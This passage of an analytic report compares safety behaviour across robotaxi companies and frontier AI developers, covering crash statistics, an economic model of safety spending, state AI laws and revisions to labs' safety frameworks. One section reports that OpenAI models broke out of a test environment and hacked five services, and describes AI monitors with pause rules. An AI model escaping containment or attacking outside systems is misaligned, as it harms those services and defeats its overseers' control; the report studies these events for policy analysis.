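Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but found no intent to deceive, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

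Quinn Emanuel did not list competition with Waymo among the causes, but a month after the crash, company insiders told the New York Times that Cruise had put speed ahead of safety and that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. The insiders may have been quick to blame their boss because the company was in crisis, but the race was certainly close. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then and Waymo about 7 million. In San Francisco, Cruise had started charging for driverless rides more than a year before Waymo.

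Cruise therefore resembles the capable follower that gambles in some models. But its best-documented failing was a lack of openness, and the most likely motive was to keep a permit it needed to compete at all. The possible fine for that failing was only $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Cruise offered to pay $75,000. Losing the permit did far more damage. Carscoops reports that nine senior figures left and Cruise cut 24% of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

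### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal one. They had about 3 serious or fatal crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
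|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The size of the difference depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's own rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but its advantage looks larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human figures to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, the overall difference would be about 74%. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller.

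Outsiders can check much of this, because Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government and publishes the data behind its figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. The company had not yet opened its service to the public there, so the result may reflect a learning curve or a small number of miles. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* examines 45 serious crashes and identifies one involving a mechanical failure as arguably the most clearly attributable to Waymo.

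All 271.3 million miles come from the five areas in the table, so the comparison leaves out Waymo's newest cities. The figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, where Waymo had some of its most public failures in 2026.

### Tesla's two million miles

Tesla has a much shorter driving record. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, uses federal crash reports to track the company's robotaxis. Tesla first ran them with an employee in the front seat as a monitor, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Through September, the cars drove nearly 2 million miles without a monitor and had 24 crashes, or about 12 per million miles.

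That rate can't be compared with the injury rates in the table, because most of the 24 crashes apparently injured nobody. Motorhead mentions one crash that put someone in hospital. At Waymo's rate, 2 million miles would produce one or two injury crashes. It will take many more miles to find out whether Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's or considerably more dangerous.

Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that Tesla's head of AI claimed in July more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead counts three crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. But the two mileage figures complicate Motorhead's argument that crashes rose faster than mileage. If both measure the same kind of driving, Tesla's crash rate fell from roughly 20 per million miles up to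 late July to about 10 afterwards.

A person was driving the Tesla by remote control in five of the robotaxi crashes, three of them after January, usually because the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. This suggests Tesla took the employee out of the car before its software could handle every situation alone.

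The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news item, adds that in the four crashes during driverless service, the cars were moving at about 5 mph or less. The two crashes that caused injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board.

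### Did the followers cut corners?

Uber clearly moved too quickly. Cruise may have expanded too quickly as well, but misleading its regulators was a different failing. Tesla is harder to judge because outsiders could not tell whether its software was ready when the company removed the safety monitors.

Being behind does not explain why Uber moved to one operator while Cruise kept two. Lack of money is not a good explanation either. General Motors, Tesla and Amazon all had the money to be careful, and Uber dropped the second operator to get more cars on the road. Selection also now distorts the comparison, because two of the companies with the worst records are no longer among the followers. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

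A follower could also wait to see how the leader's cars perform, as in the model in which one firm's release shows its rival whether a similar product is safe. But it would learn little from Waymo's record if its own cars work differently. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras. According to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, once argued that combining sensors in this way, which Waymo treats as a safety investment, increases risk.

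### Lead, money and time

Waymo was cautious before there was a market to lead. In 2013 Google let employees try a system that drove on freeways while they supervised it. Reuters reported in October 2017 that some of them had napped, put on make-up or used their phones, and that Google had stopped developing systems that needed human supervision as a result. Uber reduced the number of operators in each test car to one that autumn.

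Tesla took the opposite course and sells a system that its customers must supervise. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the number of miles driven, this count does not show whether the systems make driving more dangerous.

Google could give up its supervised system because it earned its money from advertising and had no close rival in self-driving cars. It had started six years before Uber set up its own unit. Money, time and a long lead could therefore explain the decision, but so could managers who cared more about safety. Following Waymo over time can help separate these explanations. Waymo's lead widened after Cruise stopped operating, which should have made it more careful according to many race models.

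### Waymo on the freeways

California's utilities regulator approved Waymo's freeway rides in March 2024, but Waymo did not offer them to the public until November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes millions of miles of testing on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, as well as work with the highway patrol on procedures.

In six incidents on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and entered freeway construction zones. The company's safety committee began to review them on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that Waymo then identified seven more incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway rides on 19 May and in June recalled all 3,871 cars that used the software. NHTSA's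 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

A software recall is less of a burden for Waymo than for most carmakers, because it owns all the affected cars. Suspending freeway rides was a larger sacrifice. Waymo later returned to the freeways, but its corrections proved insufficient. Three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving in California and called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. By the end of November it had issued two more safety recalls,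 one of which had no fix yet.

Despite these failures, Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag appears to have fallen. Understanding AI reported 34 such crashes in the first 96 million miles, through June 2025, and Waymo's newer figures imply about 45 in the next 175 million. If Waymo counted the crashes the same way in both periods, the rate fell by about a quarter.

But a larger fleet meets unusual situations more often. Waymo's cars drove 96 million miles up to June 2025 and 175 million in the following year. A mistake that they make once every million miles would have happened 175 times in that year, so engineers have less time to correct it before it happens again. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* lists several other situations that Waymo's cars handled badly, including a power cut that disabled traffic signals, flooded roads and school buses.

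In May Waymo stopped its freeway rides on its own initiative, but in November it stopped them only after the DMV had intervened. The rewards of growth may be enough to explain why it waited in November. Waymo was already selling 500,000 rides a week in March, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and planned to expand to more than 20 cities by the end of the year. Pressure from a close rival is not an obvious explanation, because Tesla had driven less than 1% as far without anyone in the car. With such a long lead, Waymo could probably have expanded more slowly and still stayed in first place.

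## What the industry findings predict for AI developers

The industry findings are useful for AI only if they rule out some of the ways AI developers might behave, because people can find support in them for opposite views. For example, someone could cite Waymo's crash record as evidence that leaders are careful, or its trouble on the freeways as evidence that they aren't.

A finding from another industry applies to AI only if the condition that produced it also holds there. Price competition seems to have made generic drugs worse because patients could not see how carefully manufacturers made them. Price competition should harm AI safety in the same way only where buyers cannot judge how safe a model is. The table applies this reasoning to seven mechanisms.

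| Mechanism | What the industries showed | Does the condition hold in AI? | Frontier developers | Second-tier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | New truckers crashed more than established ones | Partly; nobody has experience of the worst accidents | Good tests for familiar failures | Basic gaps in testing that shrink with each release |
| Money to spare | Smaller airlines had more accidents when profits fell | Yes, but some followers are very rich | Can afford large safety teams | Rich followers do more than poor ones |
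| Reputation at stake | Restaurant chains kept cleaner kitchens than independents | Only for harm that people can trace to a developer | More care over failures that make news | Less care, above all where others run the model |
| Price pressure | Drug makers with more competitors had more serious recalls | Yes, most of all for open-weight models | Weak for the best models, stronger for cheap ones | Cuts to tests that customers cannot see |
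| Reward for being first | Scientists in a race worked faster and less well | Yes, though rivals often catch up within months | Less testing when a rival is close | Hurried releases if close behind the leader |
| Demanding buyers | Suppliers sent cleaner beef to schools than to other customers | Yes for businesses, but only for their own risks | More work on reliability and privacy | The same where they sell to large firms |
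| Visibility of harm | Kitchen scores rose once restaurants had to display grades | Weakly; developers choose much of what outsiders see | More effort on whatever they must publish | Little published, so little to lose |

For frontier developers, money, reputation and demanding buyers encourage more safety work, while the reward for being first encourages less. A developer's wealth and customer base change slowly, but its lead over the nearest rival can disappear in a month. Leaders are therefore likely to do more safety work than followers on average, but to cut back when a rival gets close.

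Most of the mechanisms suggest that second-tier developers will do less safety work, unless they have rich owners or large business customers. It is unclear whether a close follower will gamble or wait, because the race models make conflicting predictions and the robotaxi companies that tried to catch up with Waymo did not all behave the same way.

### Where AI differs from the other industries

No accident record exists for the worst harms feared from AI. Suppose each of three developers had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of five years without one would be 86%. If competition raised each developer's risk to 3% per year, the chance would still be 63%, so researchers could learn little from a clean record about how careful the developers were. They have to judge AI developers by their precautions, whereas in trucking and aviation they could also count crashes.

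An AI developer's failure may also harm everyone. A trucking company that causes a fatal crash loses business to its rivals, but a large enough AI catastrophe would hurt the rivals too, along with people who had never used AI. In that case, a leader's larger reputation gives it little reason to take extra care, because careful and careless developers would suffer together. A shared danger can also encourage cooperation, as it did among the Covid-19 vaccine makers. Those companies could easily check whether the others were keeping their promise, but AI developers would find it harder to check work done inside a rival company.

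A developer cannot recall an open-weight model the way Waymo could take its cars off the freeways. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, so a dangerous hacking ability that first appears in a closed model may be freely available about half a year later. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has good reason to test for longer before release. But it may earn nothing from most of the people who download the model, and it is unlikely to pay for the harm they do.

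Capability research and safety research also overlap. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer that spends heavily on it may only want more customers. Safety research can even lead to riskier releases, as in the race model where players take more risks when the technology is safer. Precautions that reduce a developer's sales or slow it down, such as delaying a release or testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, are better evidence of its willingness to invest in safety.

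### Business customers who pay for a safer model

Some safety work pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The developer loses nothing directly, but an agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

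The developer decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add more safety training before it competes for travellers. An agency's accident costs per sale are b/S^β, where S is the model's safety level, b is the cost at a safety level of 1, and β measures how quickly these costs fall as S rises. With β = 1, doubling S halves the accident costs.

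The safety level is S = k + n^ρ, where k is the agency's training data and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data suits an agency's needs less well than the agency's own data. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units of the developer's data raise an agency's safety level as much as 5 units of its own, but the developer's data helps every agency.

Each agency adds data until one more unit would cost more than it saves. Suppose ten agencies each aim for a safety level of 8, and every unit of data costs the same. If the developer received the full value of its work, it would supply 25 units and each agency would add 3, for a total of 55. But bargaining gives the developer only part of that value. With a half share and a fixed subscription fee, it supplies 6.25 units and each agency has to add 5.5, for a total of 61.25. The model is equally safe in both cases,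 but the industry spends 11% more on data in the second.

The developer's underinvestment lowers the final level of safety only if the agencies add nothing. In the model, this happens when there are many customers, because the developer's work is then worth so much that it exceeds each agency's own target. In that case, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, halving the developer's share reduces the safety level by about a fifth and raises accident costs by about a quarter.

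Competition leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer agency has lower costs and can take business from the others. But competition also reduces each agency's profits, and therefore how much it is willing to spend on safety.

Tsoy also sketches a case with several competing developers and finds that fees fall while safety levels stay the same. An agency with an alternative supplier can bargain harder, but each improvement in safety is still worth as much to it. This conflicts with the race models, in which developers invest less in safety when a rival is close. The results probably differ because safety work in Tsoy's model costs money but never delays a release. The model therefore fits the steady improvement of a product already on sale better than the last weeks before a launch.

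The analysis has no leader or follower, but it suggests one way rank could matter. A developer's safety work helps all its customers at once, so a developer with more customers gains more from it. In the example, a developer with 20 agencies would supply 25 units of data instead of 6.25. Leaders with many business customers should therefore do more safety work than followers with few. A business that runs an open-weight model gets no further safety training from a supplier, and Tsoy finds that it generally ends up with a less safe model.

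Making the developer liable for harm that its customers already pay for would change little, because the developer would raise its fees to cover the cost. Liability for harm that nobody pays for now should increase safety if training can prevent most of that harm. If training can prevent little of it, the liability may mainly reduce profits and could also reduce safety investment.

### Risks that customers would not pay to avoid

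Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. A bank would probably pay to avoid an AI that gives false advice, insults clients, leaks account details, or deletes the wrong files. All of these errors cost the bank money, and it can discover many of them in a trial.

The same bank gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. An attack would harm the bank no matter which developer's model the stranger had used. The bank also has little reason to pay for precautions against a model escaping its developer's control during research, before the bank has bought anything.

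Cyberattacks fall between these cases. Banks are common targets and want attackers to have weaker tools, but buying from a careful developer does not stop criminals from using another model. Customers may even pay for fewer safeguards. A security company that tests its clients' defences has a legitimate use for a model that can hack, and the model is worth less to the company if it refuses half of these requests.

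Reputation could fill part of this gap, since businesses might avoid a developer whose model had contributed to a disaster. That threat works only if investigators can identify the model and the developer takes the threat seriously before a disaster happens.

### The size limits in three state laws

Three US states have passed laws on catastrophic risks, which customers have little reason to pay to reduce. The laws define these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

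| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Computing power that makes a model a "frontier model" | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Yearly revenue that makes its developer "large" | More than $500 million | The same | The same |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
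| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |

Under all three laws, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk. The revenue figure is for the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of companies under the same ownership. A company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

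Lawmakers narrowed two of the laws before they took effect. California addressed opponents' concerns about SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold and dropping a requirement for audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York switched from defining large developers by computing power to defining them by revenue, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

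Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Mistral is the clearest example of a second-tier developer below the revenue threshold. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reports that its annualized revenue was just over $400 million early in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, so its 2025 revenue must have been well under $500 million. Mistral hopes to reach $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Steady growth to that target would bring its 2026 revenue to about $700 million, and it would count as large in 2027 if it had trained a frontier model.

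The revenue threshold may exclude Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Amazon and Alibaba far exceed it, so only the computing threshold could exclude them. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying six by the number of parameters it uses for each token, or word fragment, and by the number of tokens in its training data. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model that used 50 billion and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the computing threshold. Later training also counts towards the total, but it would have to add about ten times as much computing as the original run to reach the threshold.

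The computing threshold can also exclude a leading developer's model. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor, as saying Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so the law can leave out a capable model trained with less computing even when it applies to the developer.

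These limits follow the same reasoning as the exemptions for small farms and have the same weakness. A small developer could still cause a large accident if millions of people can download its model. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the same law that their models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

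### Five predictions that could fail

These predictions are a weaker test than forecasts made in advance because much of the conduct they concern has already happened, but the record can still contradict them.

The industry findings predict that frontier developers will do more safety work than second-tier developers and publish more of it. The prediction fails if several second-tier developers match them in independent comparisons. If the difference disappears when companies of similar wealth are compared, wealth explains it better than rank does.

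The industry findings predict that leading AI developers will loosen their safety commitments as their lead shrinks, starting with those that slow them down, such as a promise to hold back a dangerous model. If a leader kept such a promise while a rival overtook it, that would be strong evidence against this prediction. If leaders loosened their commitments just as often while their lead was growing, pressure from close rivals would be a poor explanation for the loosening.

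Among second-tier developers with equally capable models, the richer ones should take more precautions. If Amazon and Alibaba test and disclose no more than much smaller companies, lack of money cannot be the main reason second-tier developers neglect safety.

The industry findings predict that developers will protect their customers before they protect other people. A second-tier developer would then test its model's reliability more thoroughly than its potential to help people make weapons, and would cut the weapons tests first when short of time. The prediction fails if second-tier developers with no legal obligation to run the weapons tests run them as thoroughly as the leaders do.

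Finally, developers just above the legal thresholds should publish more about catastrophic risks than similar developers just below them. New York will make this easier to check by publishing a list of large developers, which must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Mistral could provide a direct comparison if it crosses both thresholds. If it then publishes no more than before, the law has probably not changed what it discloses.

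## The leading AI developers: safety commitments as rivals close in

If close rivals push leading companies to give up safety, we would expect them to start by dropping the commitments that slow them down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework and since revised it, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It sets two capability levels for each. A "High" model could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release one without sufficient safeguards. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

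A clause headed "Marginal risk" covers the case where a rival builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then be more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and that it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

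Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The last condition rules out one kind of race to the bottom, because OpenAI's safeguards cannot become weaker than the rival's. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum level of protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, the clause would let OpenAI drop to 60%, as long as it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed.

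That judgment becomes easier to make as more companies make it. Suppose attackers try every weakly guarded model and have an independent 10% chance of success with each. Their chance of succeeding at least once is 10% with one such model and 41% with five. The fifth model adds less than 7 percentage points, the smallest increase of the five, so its developer could truthfully call its own contribution small even though the total risk has quadrupled.

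Google uses similar reasoning with fewer conditions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company considers other public models when deciding whether a release is acceptably safe. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google expects its own release to add little risk. The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps this reasoning. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce when it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards.

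### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time (quoted in PC Gamer). The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

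- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness and growth.
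- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

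Anthropic was blunter with journalists. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic thus named competitive pressure itself, whereas outsiders had to infer it at Uber and Cruise. But blaming competitors is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, so these statements don't prove why Anthropic made the decision.

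Three narrower commitments replaced the old one. In these, "highly capable" means a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
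| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic promises no delay in the case that worries race modellers most. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be, and Anthropic's first commitment follows much the same logic. In mid-November 2026, only about five points separated first place from third on the Intelligence Index, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead.

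Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The change also weakens future promises by Anthropic and other companies. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down. Rivals have much less reason to do so if the firm may withdraw its promise once keeping it becomes burdensome.

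### Google's hold and the reviewers' verdict

Google DeepMind retreated in smaller steps. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that it "would put on hold" a model's deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if the model reached the warning thresholds before safeguards were ready. In the second, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. The response plans in the September 2025 and April 2026 versions do not mention a hold.

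Google still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before it releases a dangerous model to the public. To keep developing such a model, Google mainly has to protect it from theft, and it can meet that requirement by matching the security of similar models elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades companies' safety practices, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its outside reviewers said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

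Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's own documents support the finding, but OpenAI's case is less clear. Its 2025 framework lets it respond to careless rivals, but still requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before OpenAI had to apply that rule.

### OpenAI pauses some of its training

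In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Its other research and product work continued.

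OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor its models during training and testing. If staff cannot rule out a serious threat within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If that activity used half of a company's computing power, monitoring it would use another 10% of the company's total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power.

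This is the strongest evidence that a leading developer will give up time for safety while its rivals are close. It also fits the prediction that companies are most careful about harm that people can trace to them, since Hugging Face was a named victim and the attack made headlines. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but that it had made them more urgent.

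The pause covered less than the "further development" that OpenAI must halt under the framework. OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under its strictest new security rules. Compliance with the framework depends on whether those rules meet the Critical standard, which OpenAI had left undefined in 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI did not use the clause about careless rivals to justify continuing. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index, so OpenAI had kept its place among the leaders despite the delay.

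OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the announcement to call for tools to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and countries. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of a joint pause. But they would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They are in the same position as the two firms in Choi and colleagues' model, which would both earn more by waiting but both release early.

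### How long the companies test

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both loosened their published testing schedules. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, had grown sixfold. In 2025 it promised only that it would test its most powerful models "regularly". In October 2024 Anthropic doubled its interval from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing.

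OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It now runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and adds slower work by human experts if an internal advisory group asks for it.

Most of the evidence on how much time is spent on testing comes from unnamed people. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the process, that testers who once had months now had days. OpenAI said publicly that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023.

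Some of the evidence that a company timed a release to beat a rival also comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that executives wanted to get ahead of Google. The Washington Post, also citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week. A spokesperson acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied that the company had cut corners.

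These accounts are consistent and come from several people, but people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues. Shorter testing is also not always worse, since software can repeat in hours what took experts weeks, and a small update needs less testing than a new generation of models. All the accounts concern OpenAI, so they cannot show whether it tested for less time than Anthropic or Google.

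OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This is a weakness because a model can do harm inside the company that builds it, as the Hugging Face attack later showed.

### Restricted models and published risks

Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, some in runs that cost less than $50. The lost sales may be smaller than they seem, because a company can charge selected customers high prices and may lack the computing power to serve everyone. Google also gave only selected users access to the model that won it first place in October, though a company may do that simply because a product is unfinished.

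Other limits came from the US government. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, in June 2026. Within days the Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

Obeying such orders reveals little about a company's own willingness to be careful, but the orders can still affect how companies compete. When the same limit applies to every leading developer, a careful company no longer loses customers to a careless one, much as the FDA's standard protected the Covid-19 vaccine makers from each other. A limit on only one company gives its rivals time to catch up.

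Anthropic has also added commitments that do not depend on what rivals do. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing its safeguards and the dangers its models pose. If its main justification for continuing is that competitors pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. In February 2026, none of Anthropic's models required it.

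Google DeepMind has added lower warning levels, which trigger precautions before a risk becomes severe, and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the research institute GovAI, describes the new version of the framework as a meaningful improvement but criticises Google for not explaining who can block a release.

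Both companies therefore strengthened reporting, security and early warning while weakening their promises to stop. The industry findings predict this pattern, because a company that pauses can fall behind its rivals, whereas reporting only takes staff time.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic argues that a careful developer makes the world safer by keeping up with its rivals. It expects other companies to build powerful AI whether or not it does. In its view, a company with leading models can study their dangers directly and has more influence on rivals and lawmakers than one that has dropped out. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose that influence and the less careful companies would continue.

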